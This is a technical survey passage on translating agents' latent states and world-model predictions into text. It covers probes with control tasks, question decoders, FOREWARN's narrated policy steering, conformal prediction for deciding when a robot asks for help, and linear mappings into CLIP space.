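| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
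| What is the red object near the table? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What colour is the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |

Every agent that received images learned to visit all the objects, on average more than once each, so each agent had received enough information to answer. But the decoder could name shapes and colours only from SimCore's latent state. CPC|A also predicts, so prediction alone doesn't explain the result. Predicting pixels seems to have made the difference, as reconstruction does for Dreamer. However, CPC|A is only one contrastive design, so its result is weak evidence about other models that don't predict pixels. The V-JEPA 2 encoder, for example, supported good answers about videos without reconstructing pixels.

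Accuracy varied widely between question types. Two types ask whether the room holds equal numbers of two colours or two shapes. On one of them, the question-only decoder was right 70% of the time and SimCore's decoder only 73%. The plain LSTM agent also did better at counting than its overall score suggests, with 38% against 24% on questions such as how many blue objects there are. The agent earns a reward for each new object, and its network receives the last reward as an input, so its state may encode the number of objects in the room but not their colours.

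Das and colleagues repeated the colour question in DeepMind Lab, a different simulator, with six objects per room and unchanged settings. SimCore again scored highest, and the other two scored close to each other and well below it.

### What a right or wrong answer shows

For one-word answers, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = H(y \mid h, q) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid h, q)\,\|\,p_\phi(y \mid h, q)\big)\big]$$

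The entropy $H$ is how uncertain an ideal reader of the latent state would still be about the true answer. The KL term is the extra loss from the decoder falling short of this ideal.

A decoder can fail because the latent lacks the content or because the decoder cannot extract it. Das and colleagues tested this by varying the decoder's number of computation steps. With SimCore, accuracy on the shape question rose as the decoder went from 1 step to 12, then fell with more steps. A one-step decoder would therefore have understated how much shape information SimCore's latent contained. With the plain LSTM agent, no number of steps raised accuracy above chance, which suggests that its latent lacked shape information, at least in a form this kind of decoder could learn to read.

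The results for CPC|A are harder to interpret. When Das and colleagues reconstructed a top-down map of the room, they got a lower error from CPC|A's latent than from the plain LSTM agent's, so it held more information about the layout. But no version of CPC|A they tried answered questions better than chance. Its state may have recorded where things were but not what they were, or it may have recorded both in a form the question decoder couldn't use.

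One result in the table suggests that training a decoder can go wrong. On "Is there a cushion?", the plain LSTM agent's decoder scored 54%, while the question-only decoder scored 63%. A well-trained decoder can always match that baseline by ignoring the latent. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

A correct answer from the decoder shows that the latent narrows down the answer, but the agent may not have computed that answer. Suppose an agent's memory stored every image it had received without processing any of them. The entropy $H$ would be as low as for a memory that listed "green chair, blue table", and a strong enough decoder could do all the recognition itself. If the latent instead holds a list of objects, the decoder can count the tables and chairs and compare the totals, even if the agent never did.

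Das and colleagues also tested whether the decoder had memorised particular pairings of colour and shape by removing some of them from its training questions. For example, the training questions might include blue cars and green tables, but never a blue table. On the missing combinations, the decoder with SimCore did substantially better than chance, though somewhat worse than on the familiar ones, so it wasn't merely matching each latent to a stored colour–shape pair. Das and colleagues take this as only circumstantial evidence that SimCore's latent also represents colour and shape separately, since the separation could come from the decoder.

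### How powerful the decoder should be

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) describe a test of how much a decoder can learn by itself. They studied *probes*, small networks that predict a property such as part of speech from a language model's internal vector for a word. They point out that if the vectors lose no information about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

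Their *control task* assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same in every sentence. For example, "cat" might always be labelled a verb. Because the labels don't follow grammar, a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
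|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The thousand hidden units raised the probe's score by 0.1 points on real grammar and 21.6 points on random labels, so its high score on grammar is weak evidence that the vectors organise words by grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe exploited. The property may still be present.

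A very simple decoder can instead miss information that the latent contains. In LeWorldModel, a linear model recovered a block's angle less well than a small neural network did, so testing only the linear model would have underrated the latent. The choice of measure can also change which latent looks better. When Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of a language model with linear probes, the first layer had slightly higher accuracy (97.2 versus 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 versus 26.0).

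*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the test because the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a language model as the probe and got 74% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This was the worst selectivity of any probe in the comparison, though another test in the same paper ranked the probe best. The paper's explanation is that success on random labels may not come from the probe alone, because the representation may supply what the probe needs to learn them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the vectors, which takes into account the effort of learning them as well as the final accuracy.

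An agent's latent states have no word types to attach random labels to. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a probe could score well just by detecting how far a chain of reasoning has progressed. It trains a control probe on real labels shuffled among states at the same position in the chain. For a robot, one could shuffle labels among states from the same second of the same task. A decoder that had only learned that the cup is probably in the gripper late in the task would do equally well on the shuffled labels.

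Das and colleagues relied on comparing decoders of the same design across agents. The decoder stayed at chance with the plain LSTM agent, so its capacity alone can't explain the 72% accuracy with SimCore. It could still have performed much of the computation that turned SimCore's memory into an answer.

Simple baselines do surprisingly well on robots too. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) trained probes on vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take images and a written instruction and return movements. The probes predicted a value for each moment of simulated tasks. In one test, the best policy's features explained 76% of the variance, a random projection explained 56%, and the features of another policy, π0, explained only 30%.

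*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) names individual internal features of π0.5, a later policy, running on a physical robot. It chooses each name using some attempts at a task and checks the name's precision and recall on others. Random directions in the latent space also receive names this way. In the part of the network that produces movements, hundreds of them receive names for concepts that hold throughout an action, so the paper counts these concepts separately. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) avoids training a probe by applying a policy's own action output to its intermediate layers, but this produces a movement that someone still has to put into words.

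### True labels and mistaken beliefs

The labels come from the simulator's record, so they describe the actual state of the world. The loss is lowest when the decoder outputs $p(y \mid h, q)$, the probability that $y$ is the true answer to question $q$ given the latent state $h$. Such a decoder predicts the world from the latent state, and its output describes the latent state itself only if the agent has perceived the world correctly.

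*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes agents with false beliefs about where objects are in a grid. An agent has to step on one object before fetching its preferred one, but it observes only a 5 × 5 window around itself. When it steps on the first object, the four others swap places with a probability of 0.1. If this happens outside the window, the swap doesn't affect the agent's internal state or policy at the next step, so it still acts as if the objects had not moved.

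Suppose we trained a decoder on the true locations in this game. Right after an unseen swap, the latent is the same as if nothing had happened, so the decoder must give the same answer in both cases. It would give the old location a probability of at least 0.9, which describes the agent's belief well. If the object has moved, the loss would be at least 2.3 nats, compared with at most 0.11 nats if it has not, and an accuracy score would count the answer as an error. Training would therefore penalise the decoder for reporting the mistaken belief, even though it has no better answer to learn here.

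A decoder trained on true environment states can learn to correct an agent's mistake if the mistake leaves a trace in the latent. Suppose the robot arm's camera underestimates the distance to shiny mugs. A shiny mug fourteen centimetres away gets nearly the same latent as a dull mug at ten, except that the latent also encodes the shine. The planner ignores the shine, so the gripper closes before it reaches the mug. A decoder trained on true distances will learn to output "fourteen" whenever the latent encodes both "ten" and "shiny". It will score better than a decoder that outputs "ten", but an engineer needs the "ten" to understand why the gripper missed.

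A procedure in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. It fits a decoder $D$ from latents to physical quantities such as angles, using only latents that the encoder computed from real observations. It then freezes $D$ and also applies it to the latents that the world model predicts. With $d$ as the error relative to the true next state $s_{t+1}$, the excess error is

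$$E_{\text{excess}} = d\big(D(\hat z_{t+1}), s_{t+1}\big) - d\big(D(z_{t+1}), s_{t+1}\big)$$

Since $D$ never trained on predicted latents, it could not learn to correct the predictor's typical errors. Similarly, one could train the text decoder only on dull mugs and then apply it to shiny ones, which would make the mistaken "ten" more likely to appear in its output. This works only if the designer can identify cases in which the agent perceives correctly. The decoder's text also becomes less trustworthy the further the new latents lie from those in training.

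Another option is to train the decoder to report the Bayesian belief instead of the true state. The Bayesian belief is the probability of each state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) compared agents' hidden states with these beliefs. As the agents learned, their hidden states came to share more information with the beliefs about variables that mattered for the task, and less with those about irrelevant ones. In the game with the swapping objects, the correct label would then be "probably still at the old location". But the Bayesian belief is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the agent's observations, and an agent that reasons badly will believe something different. If people write the labels instead, a decoder can learn to reproduce their mistakes,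 a problem that has prompted theoretical work on how to train an honest reporter.

The labels also limit the decoder's vocabulary, as with the captions that never mentioned a handle. The objects in the L-shaped room come in three sizes, but no question template covers size, so the decoder never learned to answer "small" or "large". "Near" means within the distance set by the question-generating program, even if the agent's latent state has no boundary at that distance. The questions also supply content, because "What shape is the green object?" implies that there is a green object.

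### Decoders for cars, chess engines and robots

More recent systems replace the small question decoder with a large language model. A trained network, called a projector or adapter, converts the agent's latents into vectors the same size as the model's word vectors and inserts them into the language model's input.

Several of these systems read driving models, which often represent their surroundings as a bird's-eye-view grid with a vector for each patch of ground. *BEV-LLM* (2025) uses a one-billion-parameter language model to caption a grid that combines camera images with laser measurements, and it improved on earlier systems' BLEU scores by up to 5%. It receives only perception data, so it can describe the traffic but not the car's plan. *LMAD* (2025) also gives the language model the features that a driving system uses to predict other vehicles' movements and plan its own. *GridDriver*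 (2026) condenses the grid into 324 vectors, and its language model plans the car's trajectory itself, following a navigation instruction. The model can explain the decision after planning, or write the explanation first, so that the plan can depend on it. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) connects a language model in a similar way to a frozen Dreamer world model, to read the futures it predicts.

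*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) connects a chess engine, Lc0, to a language model. The engine stays frozen throughout, and a projector turns its 1,024-number latent into 32 vectors. In the first stage, the language model is also frozen, and the projector learns with cross-entropy to make the language model name the engine's move. Even if the engine chooses a bad move, that move is the correct label, so this stage avoids the conflict between true labels and mistaken beliefs. However, it teaches the system to report moves without the reasons for them.

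The second stage trains the projector and the language model together by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on each task's evaluation score. Two of the tasks require written text. Explanations of single moves are scored by their overlap with human comments, and another language model grades commentary on whole games. The table compares versions with 14 billion parameters, all trained by reinforcement learning.

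| What the language model receives | Explaining moves (BLEU-2) | Game commentary (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No engine | 16.1 | 0.13 |
| Vectors from a separate board encoder | 23.1 | 0.29 |
| The engine's moves and evaluations as text | 33.2 | 0.40 |
| The same text and the engine's latents | 45.8 | 0.75 |

When Harini S I and colleagues shuffled the 32 vectors, performance fell towards that of the text-only version, so the latents contributed information missing from the engine's written output. Twelve skilled players also preferred the commentary based on latents in 72% of 180 judgments. But the scores and the players' preferences measure how good the commentary is, and a comment can correctly explain why a knight move is strong even if the engine chose the move for another reason. The language model can also try out moves and query the engine about the resulting positions, so a comment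 may contain analysis that the engine did not perform when choosing its move.

Some robot systems also use the text to train the agent. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) trains one model to imitate an expert's movements and to describe what it is doing in a short sentence, with true captions as labels. The model can learn to produce the sentence and the movement separately from the same camera image, so a correct sentence need not reflect what produced the movement.

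Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, start from a vision-language model that plans robot movements by writing out its reasoning, and train a student to do the same with six latent vectors. A small language model, the *verbalizer*, turns the six vectors $z$ back into text. It first learns with cross-entropy to reproduce the teacher's best reasoning. Then its weights stay fixed, and the student learns to produce latents that raise

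$$\log\frac{p(\tau^+ \mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{p(\tau^- \mid z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}$$

where $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$ are the teacher's highest- and lowest-scoring texts, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the verbalizer's probability for a text without any latents. Dividing by $p_{\text{ref}}$ means that a text earns no credit for being likely anyway. But the target is text the teacher wrote, and the gradient changes the latents to fit it, which is exactly what the stop-gradient in the L-shaped room prevented.

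This training raised the robot model's average score on three tests of planning and question answering to 52.8, from 48.5 without the verbalizer's loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions. They add that this doesn't affect the robot's actions, because the verbalizer is optional once training ends. For the same reason, an inaccurate description would not cause a failed grasp that might expose the error.

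## Describing imagined futures with vision-language models

Most of the decoders covered so far describe what an agent has perceived. An agent with a world model also predicts what will happen, and an engineer may want to read a prediction such as "the gripper closes on the rim and the mug tips over" before the robot's arm moves. Nobody can check that prediction against a camera image yet, because the event hasn't happened, and it won't happen if the robot chooses another plan.

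There are two routes from an imagined rollout to text. The first decodes the predicted latents into images and gives the frames to a vision-language model (VLM), which captions them:

$$z_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{world model}}\; \hat z_{t+1:t+H} \;\xrightarrow{\text{image decoder}}\; \hat o_{t+1:t+H} \;\xrightarrow{\text{VLM}}\; \text{text}$$

The second route skips the images and inserts the latents directly into a language model through a trained projection, as with the driving grids and the chess engine. The image route works with an off-the-shelf captioner, and a person can watch the same frames, but it needs an image decoder, which a JEPA lacks unless someone adds one afterwards. The direct route needs labelled examples to train the projection. Some world models learn to answer questions about the future themselves, without a separate translator.

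### Errors between the prediction and the caption

If a candidate plan has the arm grasp the mug by the rim, the world model may predict a firm grip when the real mug would slip. Cui, Arnaud and colleagues point out in *DREAMSTEER* (2026) that such errors tend to be about what happens to the objects. The planned actions largely determine how the robot moves, and the current image already shows the static scene, so the hard part is predicting how objects respond to contact, which is also what a reader of the caption most wants to know.

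Cui and colleagues measured how well imagined clips substitute for real ones. They scored real clips and decoded rollouts of the same actions with a value model, a network that rates how far a clip advances an instructed task. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.66, so one accounts for about 44% of the variance in the other. The error in the predicted latents also grew with rollout length.

A caption that reports the predicted firm grasp is faithful to the latent even if the prediction is wrong, as with the mistaken ten centimetres. Errors introduced after the prediction make the caption unfaithful.

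The image decoder can lose a detail that the latent contains. In a 64 × 64 frame, a finger inside the mug and a finger beside it may differ by only a few pixels. The decoder can also invent a detail, as when the LeWorldModel decoder had to draw the gripper at some angle. A captioner that receives only the frames can't distinguish details that came from the latent from those the decoder invented.

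A single rollout also doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. Dreamer's world model gives a probability distribution over the next latent. If a plan leads to a grasp in 60% of sampled futures and a spill in 40%, captioning one sample may produce "the arm lifts the mug" and omit the possible spill. Averaging the latents doesn't solve this, since the average may decode into a blurred image that shows neither outcome. One could caption twenty samples and count how many captions describe each outcome, but this takes twenty times as much computation.

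The last error comes from the captioner. A VLM has learned what usually happens in videos, and it may report the usual event when the frames are unclear or strange. *VideoHallu* (Li, Wu et al., 2025) tested VLMs on videos from seven generators, including OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2. Human experts wrote prompts for physically impossible events and questions about the resulting videos. In one video, a watermelon explodes when shot and then becomes whole again. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL all failed to identify the reassembly as impossible. Qwen2.5-VL suggested that the bullet had missed or that the gun was a toy.

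The best of the 20 models compared, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.8% and GPT-4o 45.5%. On questions about things that change or disappear over time, no model reached 44%. These scores understate how well the models describe ordinary generated video, because the annotators looked for questions that models would get wrong. They also date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Missing a disappearance still matters, because if a mug vanishes halfway through a rollout, a caption such as "the arm picks up the mug" hides a fault in the world model.

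A specially trained captioner had higher accuracy on more ordinary footage. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models*, Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tuned a three-billion-parameter VLM on recordings of the video game *Bleeding Edge* and applied it to footage generated by WHAM, a world model of the same game. For each clip, the VLM answered questions about which character was on screen and what the character was doing, and people graded the answers. On rollouts from the larger version of WHAM, it scored 90% for characters and 75% for actions. In six game environments not used in the tuning, it scored 66% to 83% for actions.

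The VLM did worse on rollouts from a smaller WHAM, probably because that model's frames are only 128 × 128 pixels and had to be enlarged. Actions were also harder to learn than characters. After about 4,000 training examples, the VLM named characters correctly more than 97% of the time in real footage, but when it received a single frame, its answers about actions stayed poor however long it trained. In the robot example, the object ("a mug") is likewise easier to name correctly than the action ("slips").

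### FOREWARN reads the latents directly

*From Foresight to Forethought* presents FOREWARN, a system for *policy steering*, which means choosing among the plans that a trained policy proposes, without retraining the policy. For example, a policy trained on human demonstrations may have learned to grasp a cup either by the handle or by the rim with a finger inside. If the cup holds a guest's water, only the handle grasp is acceptable, but the policy doesn't reliably choose it.

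FOREWARN works in these steps:

1. The policy samples 100 plans for the current camera images. The system sorts them into six clusters and averages each cluster into one candidate plan.
2. A frozen DreamerV3 world model predicts 64 future latents for each candidate. The system keeps 16 of them, because neighbouring latents differ little.
3. A single linear layer converts each latent into one vector of the size that a language model uses for words.
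4. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an open VLM from Meta, receives these vectors in place of the output of its own image encoder. It writes a sentence for each plan, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
5. The same VLM receives the six sentences and the task description, and picks the plan that fits the task best.

The researchers recorded 350 runs of a Franka arm for each task, including failures, and kept 50 for testing. They watched the recordings and wrote the training narrations by hand. They then trained the linear layer from scratch and tuned the VLM with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. The parameters they trained amounted to only 0.27% of the original number of parameters. The world model stayed frozen.

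In principle, the system should choose the plan $a^i$ with the best expected result for task description $\ell$:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat z \sim f(z_t, a^i)}\big[R(T(\hat z), \ell)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the world model, $T(\hat z)$ is the narration of a predicted future, and $R$ is how well that narration suits the task. FOREWARN narrates only the mean prediction for each plan, so a plan that usually works and one that always works can get the same narration. It also never computes $R$ as a number, because the VLM answers a multiple-choice question.

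The table shows how often a narration matched what happened in the recording, for picking up a cup and for picking up a bag of chips.

| Narrator | What it receives | Tuned on the narrations | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Latents of the true future | yes | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Llama (FOREWARN) | Predicted latents | yes | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Llama | Current image, planned actions as text | yes | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
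| GPT-4o | Real future frames | no | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | Decoded frames of the predicted future | no | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The researchers judged the matches themselves. They had first tried two automatic measures, one based on shared word sequences and the other on the similarity of sentence vectors. Neither cleanly separated narrations of different grasps, since "grasps the cup by the handle" and "grasps the cup by the rim" differ in only one word. The same weakness affects BLEU, which several systems in earlier sections rely on.

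In one example, the arm grips the bag by the middle, but GPT-4o wrote that it held the edge. It made the same error when given the real frames, so neither the world model nor the image decoder can have caused it.

### Latents against pixels, or tuned against untuned?

*From Foresight to Forethought* argues that aligning the VLM with the latents lets it understand details that it can't get from reconstructed images. The gap between 0.82 and 0.35 can't be attributed to the input alone, because the two rows also use different language models with different training. FOREWARN's narrator was trained on hundreds of narrations of these tasks, while GPT-4o was not trained on them and had only a prompt with hints, such as to watch which part of the object the gripper holds.

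The appendix describes no narrator trained on future frames. The tuned Llama without a world model used the same labels, but it had to infer the outcome from a list of gripper positions. Its score of 0.37 shows that predicting the outcome helps, but not whether latents are better than pixels for describing it.

Results from Hendriksen and colleagues suggest how much tuning alone can improve a model that reads pixels. On real gameplay, untuned VLMs with two to ten billion parameters scored at most 29.7% on actions. After tuning, their VLM answered 83% of open-ended questions about actions correctly with only two frames per clip. They tuned only the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, which holds 0.07% of the parameters. The gain is as large as the gap between FOREWARN and GPT-4o. Some of it may come from learning the expected wording, because the scoring compares answers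 with a reference text, and the result may not carry over from video games to robot tasks.

Tuning doesn't always help so much. When Li and colleagues added 800 questions about generated videos to a VLM's training, its accuracy on their test rose by about 3%. But their test involved noticing any impossible event in any video, a much broader task than FOREWARN's, which is to name one of a few grasps.

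The missing experiment is to tune Llama on the same handwritten narrations with the 16 decoded frames as input. If Llama then scored around 0.8, the main advantage of the latents would be speed. FOREWARN needs one vector for each predicted state, whereas an image takes many, and narrates all six plans in 1.3 seconds.

Comparisons within each type of narrator are cleaner. Moving from the true future to the predicted one lowers the latent route's score by three points and the image route's by seventeen. Both routes use the same world model, so the image route's larger drop probably comes from turning latents into images, or from GPT-4o handling the blurred images poorly. The labels may also be a reason.

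### The narrator can correct the prediction

During tuning, the VLM received the latents that the world model predicted from the first frame and the recorded actions, but the label described what happened in the recording. If the world model predicted a firm grasp and the real arm knocked the cup over, the correct answer was that the arm knocked the cup over. As with the shiny mug, the VLM could learn to correct such mistakes.

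There is weak evidence that this happened. In a separate analysis of each component on the cup and bag tasks, the researchers rated the world model correct in 78% of cases and attributed most of the system's failures to it. In the main test, the narrations matched the real outcome 82% of the time. If the narrator only described the predictions, it could be right more often than they were only through lucky mistakes. However, the four-point gap could easily be chance, since the ratings come from a few dozen runs, and the predicted latents may contain information that the ratings missed.

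This correction helps with steering, because the robot needs a true forecast, but it hides the world model's fault. A designer could avoid this by tuning the narrator only on latents that the encoder computed from real frames, as in the excess-error test.

### Choosing a plan by its description

The researchers tested steering on three tasks with the real arm: the cup, the bag of chips, and moving a fork into a bowl. After training, they also changed the task descriptions. The original cup task was to serve water to a guest, which favours grasping the handle. In the new one, the handle is covered in oil, so the arm should grasp the rim. The goal of the bag task changed from not crushing the chips to holding the bag securely, and the goal of the fork task changed from hygiene to maximising the contact area.

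| Method | Original descriptions: cup, bag, fork | New descriptions: cup, bag, fork |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without steering | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 |
| FOREWARN | 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Classifier on predicted latents | 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.00, 0.10, 0.20 |
| VLM on predicted latents, no narration | 0.80, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 |
| Tuned VLM without a world model | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 |

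A classifier that produces no text did exactly as well as FOREWARN with the original descriptions but almost always failed with the new ones. It had been trained on labels of success and failure under the original description, and its input doesn't include the description. It therefore had no information that the handle was now oily, and it kept predicting success for grasps by the handle. In a related test, where each method had to predict whether a plan would fail, the classifier's accuracy on the cup task fell from 0.90 to 0.10, as one would expect if the new task had reversed nearly all the right answers.

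The policy without steering is therefore a fairer baseline. Its success rate on the new descriptions was 0.30 to 0.50, compared with 0.60 to 0.80 for FOREWARN. The paper reports 20 trials for each rate, but its margins of error are consistent with ten trials. If there were only ten, the fork result of 0.60 against 0.30 would be six successes against three. FOREWARN did better on all three tasks, which makes the improvement more credible than a result on any one task would.

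The fourth row is the closest comparison for judging whether text helps. That VLM also received the predicted latents and the task description, but it learned to name the acceptable plans without narrating them. It did no better than the unsteered policy on the new descriptions. It had trained with one description per task, so it could have learned to ignore the description. FOREWARN's narrator learned only to describe how the arm grasps the cup, and that description doesn't depend on the task. The VLM then uses its general knowledge to connect "oil on the handle" with "grasps the cup by the rim".

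*From Foresight to Forethought* concludes that the system must put predicted outcomes into text to cope with new tasks. Cui and colleagues steer a robot without doing so. They decode latent rollouts into images, and their value model scores the images against the instruction, so an engineer gets a score and a set of images rather than a text description. None of the components was trained on data from the test environment. On objects that the policy had not trained on, success rose from 23.75% to 66.25% over 80 trials, partly because they added simple fixed movements to the policy's proposals. In scenes with several objects, the robot followed the instruction in 56.25% of trials, up from 38.75%. The tasks are too different to compare the two systems directly, but a model that takes the instruction as input seems able to handle new tasks without describing the predicted outcomes in text.

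FOREWARN's text affects behaviour, unlike the text from Fast-ThinkAct's optional verbalizer. Changing "by the handle" to "by the rim" in one of the six sentences could make the system choose a different plan, and a false narration can cause a failed grasp. However, the policy generates all six plans before the VLM writes anything, so the text can explain why the system chose the rim plan but not why the policy proposed it.

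### Asking for help when the descriptions leave doubt

FOREWARN always picks one of its six plans, even when the instruction is ambiguous or none of the plans would work. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds the option "none of the above" and a rule for when the robot should ask. It also returns to using decoded images. A DreamerV3 model predicts the outcomes of ten plans and decodes them into images, which Google's Gemini 3 Flash describes in words. A second Gemini model assigns a probability to each described option.

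VLMs are often overconfident, so the robot can't take these probabilities at face value. Yuan and colleagues correct for this with *conformal prediction*, a method that uses past cases with known answers to decide how unlikely an option has to be before the system may discard it. Let $\mathcal{Y}_i^*$ be the set of correct options at step $i$ of a task. Each calibration case gets the score

$$\kappa = 1 - \min_i \min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_i^*} p(y \mid x_i)$$

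where $x_i$ contains the observation, the narrations and the instruction. The score is high if the VLM gave a low probability to any correct option at any step. With 80 calibration cases and a target of 85%, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 69th lowest of the 80 scores. In a new case, the system keeps every option whose probability is at least $1 - \hat q$.

The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same distribution as the other 80. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 69/81 (85.2%) chance of being at or below the threshold. When it is, the system has kept all the correct options.

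The robot's response depends on which options remain. If one plan is left, the arm carries it out. If several are left, the robot asks the user a question, such as which bin to use. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls, and the person's corrections train a small network that adjusts the policy's movements. In that last case, the narrations eventually influence how the robot moves, because they determine when it receives new training data.

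The guarantee holds even if the VLM's probabilities are poor, but then the threshold keeps too many options and the robot asks too often. Yuan and colleagues reduce this by having the VLM first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each intention $\theta$, and then judge the options under each one:

$$p(y \mid \text{narrations}, \ell) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \text{narrations}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \ell)$$

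For example, a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten plans end in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the VLM strongly favours the right-hand hole. If it first assigns a probability of 0.3 to the user being left-handed, in which case no plan works, that 0.3 goes to "none of the above". With a threshold of $\hat q = 0.7$, both options remain, so the robot asks.

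In a task where the arm puts a cup into one of two bins, steering without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instruction was clear, but by only 15 when it was ambiguous. Letting the robot ask added another 15 points in ambiguous cases. After training on the human corrections, the system succeeded in about 85% of trials.

The narrations in this system contain very little detail. For the grasp, the prompt instructs Gemini to report success if the wrist camera shows only part of the cup's round edge and failure if it shows a complete circle. It also includes example pictures with the correct answers. For the placement, Gemini has to write whether the cup is in the left or the right bin and whether it is standing. This is closer to classifying pictures than to open description, and a cup that changed colour or passed through the side of the bin would get the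 same sentence as a normal one.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the imagined outcomes and the narrations are correct. The 85% guarantee therefore covers only the choice among the sentences, not whether the sentences are true. If the relevant narration were wrong in one case in five, the guaranteed rate of correct choices based on true narrations could fall to 65%.

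## Mapping latent states linearly into text–image embedding spaces

FOREWARN learned its descriptions from narrations that researchers wrote by hand. Instead of new narrations, a translator can use the vocabulary of models such as CLIP, which were trained on huge collections of captioned images. It only needs to map the agent's latent state into the space where such a model compares images with text, and the simplest way to do this is to multiply the latent by a matrix.

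### How images and captions come to share a space

A CLIP-style model has one encoder for images and another for text. Both produce vectors of the same size, scaled to length one. In a training batch of $N$ captioned images, let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_i$ the vector of its caption. The loss for the image is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(u_i \cdot v_j / \tau)}$$

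and a matching term starts from the caption and compares the images. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences count. Because the vectors have length one, $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss falls as each image moves closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

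Training therefore rewards only the distinctions that help identify the right caption. If the other captions describe a beach, a bus and a wedding, the word "mug" is enough to identify it, and encoding which side of the gripper the mug is on does little to reduce the loss.

### Fitting the matrix

1. Run the agent and save its latent state $h_i$ at many moments, together with the camera image.
2. Pass each image through CLIP's image encoder to get an embedding $c_i$.
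3. Find the matrix $W$ that best predicts the embeddings from the latents:

$$W = \arg\min_W \sum_i \lVert W h_i - c_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = C H^\top (H H^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

4. Pass a list of candidate phrases through CLIP's text encoder to get $t_1, \dots, t_K$.
5. For a new latent $h$, rank the phrases by the cosine between $Wh$ and each $t_k$.

The columns of $H$ and $C$ are the saved latents and embeddings. The ridge penalty, the term with $\lambda$, keeps the weights small so that $W$ doesn't fit chance patterns in a small dataset. The method doesn't need captions of the agent's scenes, and once $W$ is fitted it doesn't need images either, so it can describe the imagined rollouts of a JEPA.

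Here is an invented example in two dimensions. The training data contain two pairs: latent (1, 0) with embedding (0.8, 0.6), and latent (0, 1) with embedding (−0.6, 0.8). With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the penalty, every entry would be twice as large, but the cosines here would be the same because they don't depend on length. In real data, the penalty shrinks $W$ most along the directions in which the latents varied least. If the mug nearly always stood at the same distance during training, distance will have little effect on the output of $W$.

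The agent now observes two new scenes. In the first, the mug is upright and the latent is (1, −0.5), so $Wh$ = (0.55, 0.10). In the second, the mug is broken and the latent is (1, 0.2), so $Wh$ = (0.34, 0.38).

| Phrase | Text embedding | Cosine, upright mug | Cosine, broken mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an upright mug" | (1, 0) | 0.984 | 0.667 |
| "a mug on its side" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.733 | 0.996 |
| "an empty table" | (0, −1) | −0.179 | −0.745 |

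In the first scene, the correct phrase scores highest. In the second, the correct phrase, "a broken mug", is not on the list, so "a mug on its side" scores highest. Its score is higher than that of the correct phrase in the first scene, so a rule that rejected low scores would not catch the mistake.

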